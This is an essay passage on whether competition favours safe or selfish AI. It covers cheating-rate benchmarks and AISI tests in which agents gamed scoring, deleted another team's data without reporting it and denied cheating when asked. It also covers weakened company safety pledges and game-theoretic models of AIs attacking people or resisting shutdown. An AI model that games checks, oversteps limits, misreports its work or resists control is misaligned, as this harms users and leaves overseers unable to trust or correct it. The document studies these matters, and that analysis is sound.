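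Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, though critics had predicted that companies would compete to build cheap reactors and let safety decline. Engineers' estimates of how often a reactor core might be damaged have also fallen. Some analysts now think the safety rules are too strict, because they have held back a technology that could reduce air pollution and climate change.

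Aviation is a better example than nuclear power of competition working, but its circumstances were unusually favourable. Crashes are widely reported, investigators can usually find the cause, and the airline loses an expensive aircraft. The victims are mostly its own customers and crew. In nuclear power, many of the companies running reactors were state-owned or had local monopolies for decades, so the industry's record is mainly evidence that strict regulation works when a government is willing to impose it.

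Even in aviation, competition has sometimes rewarded concealment. When Airbus began selling a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing hurried to offer the 737 MAX and promised airlines that their pilots would need little new training. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had deceived the US regulator about software that contributed to two crashes, in which 346 people died. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft and Boeing lost billions of dollars, but this correction came only after the harm was too obvious to overlook.

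Boudry and Friederich see two reasons why regulating AI may be harder than regulating nuclear reactors. First, a reactor has a limited number of well-understood ways to fail, such as losing its coolant, and inspectors can check each of them. A general AI might help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate political power or do damage nobody has yet thought of. Second, engineers understand how a reactor works much better than how a large AI model does. They think neither difference means that selection will favour selfish AIs, because they expect people to test a widely used AI in many ways and so select it for many requirements at once.

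That is a reasonable reply to Hendrycks's prediction about selfishness, but it doesn't show that AI will become safer as flying did. Passengers can notice a crash without understanding jet engines, while the users of an AI may need to understand what it did before they can tell that anything went wrong.

### Cheating that customers rarely see

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of how often AI agents cheat, one of 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives the share of runs in which each of twenty models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in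 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The estimates are rough. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance.

Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or doing something off limits. In one scenario, an agent was told to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this. The person who gave the instruction would have seen only the extra space. The other team would have discovered the loss later and might never have learned which AI was responsible.

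Asking an AI whether it cheated may not help. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own tests of AI models. It defined cheating as breaking an explicit rule or going outside the limits of the task, and it did not prompt any of the models to do either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI used another AI to read records of the models' actions, and it describes its cheating rates as lower bounds because that AI may have missed some cases.

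Users notice some bad behaviour. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents from sites where programmers discuss their work. About 43% concern agents that did more than they were told to, and 17% concern destructive actions such as deleting things. Only 6% concern reward hacking, and about 1% tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, an AI sorted them into categories, and there is no count of how often agents behaved well. Still, the figures are roughly what one would expect if people complained mostly about damage they could see. A missing folder is easy to notice, but a program that passes its tests because an agent altered them appears to work until it fails.

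There is no direct evidence yet that buyers avoid the models that cheat most. The tracker is only a few days old and doesn't include sales. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic, estimated late in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI together received about two thirds of what businesses spent on access to language models. Buyers may therefore have been rewarding the companies whose agents now cheat least. But those companies also sold some of the most capable models, and the estimate predates the models Gray Swan tested. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare sales of models that were similar in ability and price but differed in how often they cheated.

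Developers seem to be reducing cheating. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models all cheated in fewer than 20% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though a change of size or purpose between models might explain part of such a difference. Boudry and Friederich would expect this decline from breeders who notice a fault. It would also fit Meinke's account of reward-seeking if newer models were better at recognising when someone was likely to check, so a lower score is less reassuring when the test is easier to detect.

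Most safety data comes from the developers themselves, as Faisal notes, so an independent tracker could also help buyers choose better. But a tester that depended on developers for its income, and had competitors willing to be more lenient, would be in much the same position as Akerlof's rating agencies before 2008. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

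### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition has also affected what AI companies promise about safety. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives wrote of a global competition for leadership in AI. Two months later, OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the decision publicly.

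Anthropic's change was the most striking, given why its founders had left OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. In its new policy, Anthropic made a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports.

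These cases fit Hendrycks's expectation that rivalry weakens precautions, and clearer statements of the reasoning from inside the industry would be hard to find. They fit Shleifer's theory less neatly. His owners give up ethical conduct as their incomes fall, but Anthropic had raised $30 billion earlier that same month. It had the money to be careful but was afraid of falling behind, and the investment probably made that fear stronger, since investors had paid for a company that would stay near the front. Companies that blame their rivals also deserve a little scepticism, because rivalry is a convenient excuse for doing what they would have done anyway.

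Competition can spread safety policies as well as weaken them. After Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within nine months. Imitation later also helped to spread the idea that a company's promises could depend on what others did.

OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened their promises, yet their models have the lowest rates of cheating in Gray Swan's tests. An agent that cheats disappoints the customer who paid for it, so the company has a commercial reason to fix it. A promise to stop training protects everyone, including people who will never buy anything from the company, but the company would lose customers by keeping it. Two companies are too few to prove that competition improves one kind of safety while eroding the other, but their incentives would lead us to expect it.

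### The Pentagon as a customer

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department shows what can happen when a powerful customer objects to a supplier's limits. In July 2025, the department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

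The department said it had no interest in doing either thing Anthropic prohibited, but that a supplier should not dictate how the military operates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that the government could lawfully buy data about people's movements and web browsing, which AI could combine into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, and threatened to label it a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency powers to compel it to comply.

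Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which the government had previously reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. The label threatened Anthropic's business with every firm that works for the military. That same night, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement respected the same two limits, although it accepted the wording about lawful use. After public criticism, it added more explicit language on surveillance. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures as probable retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

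This is selection among firms by an unusually powerful customer. The department preferred suppliers with fewer side-constraints and replaced one that insisted on its own, much as Hendrycks's story would suggest. But it asked for an AI limited only by the law, not one that breaks the law and avoids getting caught. Hanson's preference for law over values would seem to support the department's position if the law already covers what AI makes possible. Amodei argued that the law on purchased data did not cover this, because legislators wrote it when no agency had enough staff to read everything it could buy.

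The people most at risk from either use, those under surveillance or in the path of a weapon, were not parties to the contract, but some customers acted on their behalf. The day after the deadline, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans were deleting ChatGPT at nearly four times the previous day's rate. This suggests that customers can care about harm to other people, which Shleifer doubted they would do in time. Their support was also worth money, since about 830,000 people paying $20 a month would bring in $200 million in a year, as much as the whole contract.

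However, they could respond only because the quarrel was public. If Anthropic had quietly agreed to remove the two limits in January, its customers would have had no reason to reward or punish anyone.

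## Could selection favour AIs that cooperate with people?

Customers and governments deliberately reward helpful behaviour, at least sometimes. Evolution has also produced such behaviour without anyone intending it. Well-fed vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that would otherwise starve. If competition among AIs worked the same way, AIs that treat people well might spread even after people had stopped choosing which AIs to copy. Hendrycks doubts this, because he expects the usual causes of cooperation in nature to make AIs help one another and leave people out.

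### Relatives and copies

A gazelle that warns its herd of a lion makes itself a target. Kin selection explains how such behaviour can spread, since the relatives it saves often carry the same genes. The condition is known as Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton:

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Roughly, *r* measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the gene for helping. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If the helper has one fewer offspring and the recipient has three more, the gene spreads when the recipient is a full sibling, because half of three is more than one, but not when the recipient is a first cousin.

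Two exact copies of an AI have a relatedness of 1, so a tendency to help copies would spread whenever the copy gained more than the helper lost. Relatedness between an AI and a person is about zero, so no benefit to the person is large enough for a tendency to help people to spread this way. Hendrycks remarks that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. He states the mathematical condition the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect his point.

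Language models inherit a great deal from people, whose writing they learn from, but so do nearly all their rivals. Relatedness counts only resemblance beyond the average, so kin selection gives AIs no reason to look after people. The same limit on relatedness weakens Hendrycks's prediction that kin selection would make AIs favour AIs in general. Kin selection would favour an AI that helped its own copies against everyone else, including other companies' AIs, so it gives AIs no reason to unite against people either.

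### Repeated dealings

Cooperation can also evolve between strangers if they expect to meet again. Suppose a person and an AI trade repeatedly, and each can either keep a bargain or cheat. Each gains 3 if both keep it and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the other gets nothing. After every round they trade again with probability δ, and each will stop cooperating for good if the other cheats once.

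An AI that always keeps its bargains can expect 3/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats at once gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Suppose AIs improve until an honest bargain with a person is worth only 1.2 to an AI, while the other payoffs stay the same. The required probability becomes (5 − 1.2)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. The AI must now expect the relationship to last 20 rounds on average, up from two. If an honest bargain is worth no more to the AI than the 1 it gets when both cheat, no probability is high enough.

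The threat also depends on people noticing that the AI has cheated them. If they notice a fraction *q* of the time, the original threshold of 0.5 rises to 1/(1 + *q*), which is about 0.83 when they catch one cheat in five. If nobody can detect an AI's bad work, it has no selfish reason to do good work, however long the relationship lasts.

Hendrycks argues that this kind of reciprocity will end once people have little to offer AIs. People rarely cooperate with ravens, for example, because ravens can do little for them in return.

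Economists reply that people could have something to sell even if AIs were better at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates this with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists call this comparative advantage. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers, and which was short of computer chips, might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for mathematics.

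This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to take the power supply and let people starve. A more general difficulty is that comparative advantage ensures some gain from trade but not a living wage. When tractors replaced farm horses, the horses could presumably still have done useful work, but most of it would not have paid for their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from over 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people own property, which would matter a great deal if AIs respected it.

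### Reputation

In indirect reciprocity, an individual that helps others gains a good reputation, and third parties then treat it better, so the same two parties don't have to meet again. In the simplest models, this can sustain cooperation if the probability of knowing someone's record is greater than the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 4, that probability must be more than a quarter. AIs could probably exceed that, since they can keep and share complete records of their dealings.

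Reputation could protect people who had nothing left to offer if AIs chose partners partly by how those partners treated people. An AI that broke a contract with a person might then lose other AIs' trust. Hendrycks's example of cows is again a problem here. People don't refuse to do business with a farmer for sending cattle to slaughter, because they learn very little from it about whether the farmer pays bills. AIs might likewise keep trusting an AI that broke its word to a person but not to another AI.

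AIs might have a reason to keep their promises to people even if they become much stronger than us. Today's most capable AI will be far behind its successors in a few years, so an AI that cared about its own future could benefit from a rule that the strong must keep their promises to the weak. Hanson's comparison with retired people lacked a reason of this kind because AIs don't grow old, but becoming obsolete could leave them in a similar position. The rule would appeal only to AIs that expected to last long enough to need it, and companies now replace their models within months.

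### Groups that include people

Darwin thought that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for each other would defeat most other tribes. Cooperation can spread this way only if the advantage of belonging to a cooperative group outweighs the advantage of being selfish within it. Suppose two companies each run 100 AIs. At the first company, 80 share useful discoveries with their colleagues, and at the second, 20 do. Each AI leaves one copy, plus twice the fraction of its colleagues that share. An AI that shares leaves 0.3 fewer copies because sharing takes effort.

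| | First company | Second company | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing AIs before | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Copies left by each sharing AI | 2.3 | 1.1 | |
| Copies left by each other AI | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Sharing AIs after | 184 of 236 | 22 of 134 | 206 of 370 |

Sharing falls from 80% to 78% in the first company and from 20% to 16% in the second, but it rises from 50% to 56% overall because the first company grows much faster. The overall rise can't last long if the companies never mix or split, because selfish AIs keep becoming more common in both.

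Hendrycks objects that people would benefit only if groups containing people did better than groups of AIs alone. Otherwise the AIs would gain by forming their own groups. He adds that competition between groups tends to make them vicious towards outsiders, as chimpanzees are towards other troops. For now, though, every company is a group that includes people, because people own it, sign its contracts and can sue it. An AI that worked badly with people would hold its company back. This does protect people, but it depends on law and people's ownership of property, which group selection did not produce.

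### Morality and reason

Perhaps more intelligent AIs would also be more moral. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that people have gradually widened the circle of those they care about, from family and tribe to foreigners and other races, and AIs might widen it further. Hendrycks replies that safety by this route depends on three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people when AIs apply them, and that AIs will act on them. Even if each assumption independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about a third.

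He doubts the second most. An AI that wanted to maximise total pleasure in the world might conclude that people use too much space and energy, and replace them with happier AIs. An AI that followed Kant might refuse to lie to people or kill them but take little interest in whether they flourished. John Rawls's approach, which asks people to design a society without knowing what place they would have in it, sounds more promising, but people who try it rarely consider that they might be cows, and AIs might likewise leave us out.

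However, developers can train an AI to behave decently from the start instead of waiting for it to discover morality. Selection will not remove this behaviour as long as it doesn't put the AI at a competitive disadvantage. If it does, somebody has to keep rewarding the behaviour for it to last. Morality therefore helps explain how an AI might come to behave well but, unlike the other explanations, not why such AIs would spread.

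### Experiments with language models

Vallinder and Hughes's 2024 experiment tested indirect reciprocity. Twelve copies of a model took turns giving away some of their resources, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. The donor could see how generous the recipient had recently been to others, so an agent that gave little could receive less later. Claude agents stayed cooperative over the generations, while GPT-4 agents became less so. In another version, agents could give up some of their own resources to reduce another agent's. The Claude agents used this punishment in a way that made them better off on average, but the other models did not.

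Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros's *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) tested direct reciprocity by entering models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments against well-known fixed strategies. The more successful players became more common in each new round. Payne and Alloui-Cros also varied the chance that a match would end after each move. When that chance was 75%, well past the point at which cooperation stops being worthwhile in the example above, Google's Gemini models cheated nearly all the time. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did badly. Anthropic's were the most willing to forgive a partner that had cheated.

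The models in both experiments are old, and newer ones might play differently. A more important limitation is that no partner became less useful than the rest. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion also cooperated very effectively with one another, while harming an outsider. Researchers could learn more about people's prospects by mixing two kinds of agent, making one kind steadily less useful as a partner, and checking whether the others still kept their bargains with it after several generations of selection.

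### Contracts with AIs

People cooperate with strangers on a far larger scale than any other animal, largely because courts enforce their bargains. AIs that traded with each other would also need rules about property and contracts, and Hanson hopes they would keep a system that protected people as well. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, have built a model based on a similar hope. They conclude that people should give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages.

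The AI in Salib and Goldstein's model has goals that differ from people's, can plan ahead, and is powerful enough to have some chance of winning a conflict. Under present law it is property, and an owner who dislikes its goals will switch it off or retrain it. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act first. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. In an earlier draft, Salib and Goldstein acknowledged that other games might describe the situation, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

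A treaty would not help, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. They argue that a right not to be switched off would not help either. People would lose as much from it as the AI would gain, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it. Withdrawal is especially likely if people see the AI growing stronger and decide to strike while they still can.

Small contracts are different because both sides gain and a court can enforce each one. Salib and Goldstein give a single sale without a contract the same payoffs of 5, 3 and 1. When a court can award damages, cheating an honest partner earns 2, less than the 3 earned by dealing honestly. The sides can repeat such sales indefinitely, but an attack ends the game. After 1,667 honest sales, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

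The result depends heavily on trade being likely to continue. Salib and Goldstein don't discount later gains, and say that doing so would generally just mean more sales were needed. But if each sale has a 99.9% chance of leading to another, the expected total gain can't exceed 3,000, however many sales are possible. Reaching 5,000 requires a chance above 99.94%. With one sale a day, the relationship would need roughly an 80% chance of surviving each year. Slow growth in the value of trade would help, though it might also increase what an attacker could seize.

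The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, whatever it has already earned. In reality, an AI might trade for years, keep its profits and then attack. At any point, attacking is the better choice if it would gain the AI more than future trade would, regardless of past trade.

Even when trade is worth more, each side needs to trust the other not to attack. Suppose peaceful trade would bring each side 6,000. An AI that thinks people are more than 50% likely to attack still does better by attacking, because if they do attack, it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. To address this problem, Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs rights early, while they are still weak, as a sign that people intend to cooperate.

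They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade between countries with peace as studies finding the opposite. All this evidence concerns groups of people, who have similar needs and are seldom so unequal that one side could do without the other.

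### Barnett's case for legal freedom

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) made a related argument about deception. He expects the first AIs with goals of their own to be too weak to take over the world. If people can switch them off or alter them at will, such AIs have a strong reason to hide what they want. If they could own property and make contracts, they could pursue their goals openly. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips would probably get more by earning money and buying them than by stealing them and risking deactivation. If the AIs turned out to share human goals, granting them these rights would do little harm, because they could give their earnings away.

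Barnett does not propose giving AIs every freedom or abandoning other controls, and he accepts that the argument fails for an AI that values breaking the rules for its own sake. A commenter on the essay thought the problem was much wider, because an AI may want something illegal no matter what the law allows. An AI that is free to own property might still gain from secretly releasing a pandemic, since AIs don't get sick. The commenter added that human societies work partly because most people never seriously look for profitable crimes, and that AIs might not share this habit.

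Barnett answered that different values seldom lead to war by themselves. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who explained war between rational opponents as a failure of bargaining, since fighting destroys things they could have divided. This is a good answer to the claim that conflict is inevitable, but it is less reassuring for the weaker side than it may seem.

### When one side is much stronger

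Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If AIs instead had a 95% chance of winning and war would destroy only 5% of resources, AIs could expect about 90% from fighting and people about 5%. Both sides would still prefer some peaceful settlements to war, but those settlements would leave people with only about 5% to 10%. As AIs become stronger, people have to accept a smaller share to keep the peace.

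The stronger side may also change the law or apply it selectively. Salib and Goldstein point to Portugal, where the Inquisition singled out rich merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets, even though this damaged Portuguese trade. They use the case to argue that AIs would need legal protection from people, but it applies equally to people who depend on AIs for protection. A legal system can also work without including everyone. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court refused to recognise land titles that private buyers had acquired directly from Native Americans. American courts kept enforcing property rights among settlers for generations while Native Americans lost most of their land.

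Salib and Goldstein consider the objection that law merely reflects power. They reply that law guides the judges, police and company managers who would otherwise treat AIs as property. That reasonably explains how law could restrain people, but not what would restrain AIs once they were doing most of the judging and policing. AIs would lose a lot by excluding people if doing so made them doubt each other's claims, or if people and AIs owned so much in common that their property was hard to separate. They could exclude people with little loss if every property register recorded which owners were human.

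Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and had no use for them. They also admit that rights could make matters worse by letting a moderately powerful AI grow rich enough to become that strong. To prevent this, they would deny AIs the right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their affairs private. In the earlier draft, they also proposed to forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence. They argue that property makes such rules enforceable, because an AI that expects people to switch it off anyway has nothing to lose, whereas one with savings can pay a fine.

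Their model represents AIs as a single player with fixed goals, so it doesn't cover which AIs would become more common under these rights. Property rights would let an AI pay for the computers that its copies need. Even without a right to reproduce, it could hire a person to run a modified copy in a country with laxer rules. AIs that spent their income this way would become more common than those that spent it on other goals, such as finding prime numbers. The rights that give AIs a reason to cooperate could therefore also help end people's control over which AIs spread, unless the ban on reproduction held everywhere.

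Barnett (2025) is less worried than most writers on AI risk about people losing control. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he observes that discussions of the subject often assume that preventing "human disempowerment" should be the main goal. He argues that freedom for AIs has moral value apart from any benefit to people.

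## Is being outcompeted by AIs a catastrophe?

Hanson goes further than Barnett. Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson expects artificial life to rule the Earth eventually and isn't alarmed. Hendrycks expects much the same if nobody intervenes, but he regards it as a disaster. Some of what looks like a disagreement about values is a disagreement about facts.

### Hanson's argument from descent

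Hanson set out his view in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). It has four steps:

1. A descendant is anything that inherits the features that shape our behaviour, with or without our DNA.
2. AIs inherit human culture, so they are our descendants.
3. Evolved creatures fear rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even strange ones.
4. People who fear future AIs for their strangeness are treating descendants as rivals, which is a mistake.

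Hanson means "descendant" literally. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he defines a thing's descendants as the later things it causes that resemble it and tend to cause more of the same. If you kick a pebble into other pebbles, their movements are technically your descendants, though friction soon stops them. If you write a novel and other writers imitate it, their novels are your descendants too. Hanson argues that culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs human tendencies, such as laughter, friendship and respect for law, so that AIs can live and work among people. He expects AIs to pass these tendencies on when they help build their successors.

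Hanson compares fear of AIs to a campaign to keep everyone on Earth because people who settled in space might outnumber those who stayed and attack them. Nobody lives in space yet, and the settlers would be our descendants, so he sees no reason to take Earth's side against them. In his earlier Quillette essay, he blamed hostility to AIs partly on prejudice against metal minds and partly on fear of change. He calls this attitude "othering" the AIs.

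### Why descent might not matter

Several readers of the blog post asked why anyone should care about descendants in Hanson's sense. People love their children because of instincts and traditions that concern children, and defining "descendants" more broadly doesn't extend that love. Hanson's own examples support this objection, since few novelists feel like parents to their imitators. He says the descendants that most deserve indulgence are those that inherit the most from us, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and seem likely to spread. But AIs that displaced our human descendants would be harming them, and so would fail the third of these tests.

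*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about how ideas spread, argues that Hanson confuses separate lines of inheritance. A person carries DNA, ideas and gut bacteria, each with its own line of descent. AIs continue the line of ideas and may compete with the line of DNA. Someone who resents this isn't making an evolutionary mistake, because the instincts behind the resentment come from DNA.

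Hanson also writes that natural selection does not favour putting one's own generation ahead of later ones. But selection doesn't favour helping the next generation as a whole, as the lions in Hendrycks's paper show. Most people have contributed only a tiny part of the writing that AIs learn from, and no more to one company's AI than to another's. So even a person who did exactly what selection favours would have little reason to support AIs at their own children's expense.

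The fact that selection favours something doesn't mean people ought to do it. Anyone who uses contraception acts against selection, and few people call that a mistake. The argument works better as advice about instincts. If someone fears AIs only because they are strange, and that fear evolved for dealing with hostile neighbours, it is fair to ask whether it suits AIs. The advice doesn't apply to people who fear AIs for other reasons.

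In an essay from the series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, Carlsmith argues that most of the writers Hanson criticises have reasons other than prejudice to worry about AIs. They think AIs are more likely than future people to kill, steal and overthrow governments, and to want things that would make the future worthless. They don't mind that AIs are made of silicon, and they are generally happy to care about AIs that have feelings. Carlsmith argues that their caution is no more prejudiced than keeping a man who likes murder away from power.

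Hanson rejects both predictions because he expects developers to train AIs to fill human roles and the law to restrain them. Carlsmith replies that an AI can fit into the economy without having human-like values, and that the law may not restrain AIs that hold most of the weapons. This part of the dispute is about what AIs will do, and calling it a choice between tolerance and prejudice hides that.

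### Heirs who are also rivals

Hanson says that future AIs are descendants, not rivals, because they don't exist yet. He accepts that once people in space and people on Earth coexist, it might make sense to promote one's own side. But the AIs that worry people may arrive within their lifetimes. Human children are helpless for years while their parents shape them, and they usually take over as their parents retire or die. An AI that starts out fully capable and seeks to take over immediately would be a rival as well as a descendant.

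Hanson recognized part of this problem in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a 2023 post in which he argued that even a future without AI would be "unaligned", because our human descendants would not share our values. Human cultures have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and he expects both to speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. People might then live alongside successors much stranger than any earlier generation's children, and more powerful than the people they were replacing. Hanson hopes that older minds could retire on their investments, but he is much less confident than he was when he compared people with pensioners abroad. He calls such hopes "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace.

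A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they never do because they don't see themselves as a group with common interests. AIs with different owners and goals might not unite against people either. This is a good reason not to assume that AIs would attack people as a group, but it is less reassuring about competition, which can displace people without any coordination, as tractors displaced horses.

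### What the heirs would be like

Whether AIs would be worthy heirs depends partly on whether they would be conscious. Bostrom feared a rich economy with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. Hanson told Hanania that he thinks even an ordinary computer has subjective experiences, an unusual view that would rule out Bostrom's scenario if it were true. Nobody has a test that could settle whether Hanson is right, and if he is wrong, an AI might inherit the habit of laughing at jokes without finding anything funny.

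In his more recent work on "cultural drift", Hanson argues that the world's cultures now change quickly, resemble one another and rarely die out, so harmful norms can accumulate without selection removing them. He sees falling fertility as the main symptom and expects it to shrink the population and eventually stop innovation. Before innovation stops, he expects about as much further progress as the old rate would have produced in a little over half a century. In an interview with The Trajectory, he warned that the present world order is likely to collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor.

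AIs could be that successor. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson expects, as Bostrom did, that digital minds would multiply until they earned only enough to subsist, unless regulation prevented it. Poverty, disease and war could then destroy them as easily as these destroyed our ancestors, and selection among their cultures would be strong again. Hanson says that if digital minds might fix cultural drift, that seems "a reason to prefer them", though most people would see such harsh conditions as a reason not to create them.

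He develops the idea in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, noting that people seem more willing to let capitalism run the world of AIs than their own. This might not happen if people love AIs enough to protect them from the market, or fear them enough to tie them to human culture by law. In *The End of Culture*, he suggests that drift might end soon after AIs replace people "wholesale in the economy".

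Hanson now hopes for strong selection among AIs, which is what Hendrycks most wants to avoid. This hope is hard to reconcile with the argument from descent, because Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us. Strong selection keeps the features that help AIs compete, which may not include laughter, friendship or democracy. AI culture is likely to contain less of ours the more competition reshapes it.

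Hanson could reply that a less human civilisation is better than a collapsed one, but that depends on his forecast of decline, which is open to dispute. The blog that criticised his use of "descendant" attributes low fertility to selection rather than drift. It argues that ideas now spread mostly between strangers instead of from parent to child, so an idea can spread even if it leads people who hold it to have fewer children. Selection among ideas would then be causing the problem that Hanson wants more selection to solve.

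*Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* reaches the opposite conclusion to Hanson's about cultural evolution among AIs. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because of a prophecy that the dead would rise and bring better herds. Tens of thousands starved. Beliefs like this have trouble spreading because they ruin the people who hold them. Until now every culture has needed living people to carry it, which has limited how harmful its ideas could become. AIs that create and pass on culture would remove that limit, so the essay calls cultural evolution running on AIs an existential risk. Its concern is for people, whereas Hanson mainly wants some adaptive civilisation to survive.

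### Disempowerment without selfish AIs

The essay builds on a longer argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), in which people lose control even though no AI is selfish, deceptive or hostile. The paper starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these institutions openly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because they are needed. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to repeat them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

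AI that does the same work more cheaply would remove much of the need for people, and competition gives each company and state a reason to use it. People would then also lose some of their open influence over companies and states, because a strike achieves nothing if the strikers' work is already automated, and customers without wages have little to spend.

Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to a "rentier state", which lives on income from a resource such as oil. A government that depends on taxing wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed, and oil income weakens that reason. Even dictators need people to carry out their orders. The 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and an army of obedient machines might have done so. Norway remained a democracy with a generous welfare state after it became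 a major oil producer, but it already had strong institutions when it found the oil, and it still needed its citizens for nearly everything else.

If people lose their wages, the state can tax the automated companies and support those people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the burden onto the state just as it is coming to depend less on its citizens. The companies would also have more money to influence politics and culture, so failures in different institutions could reinforce each other.

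At first, people might lose only relative power, growing richer while their share of the economy shrank. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold and people's income grows tenfold. They can buy ten times as many manufactured goods, but their share of all income has fallen from 100% to 1%. If land prices have risen as much as the economy, their income buys a hundredth as much land as before. People who already own their homes and farms are safe as long as they can pay the taxes and the law protects them. Everyone else could become poorer in absolute terms, and unable to afford space, energy or food.

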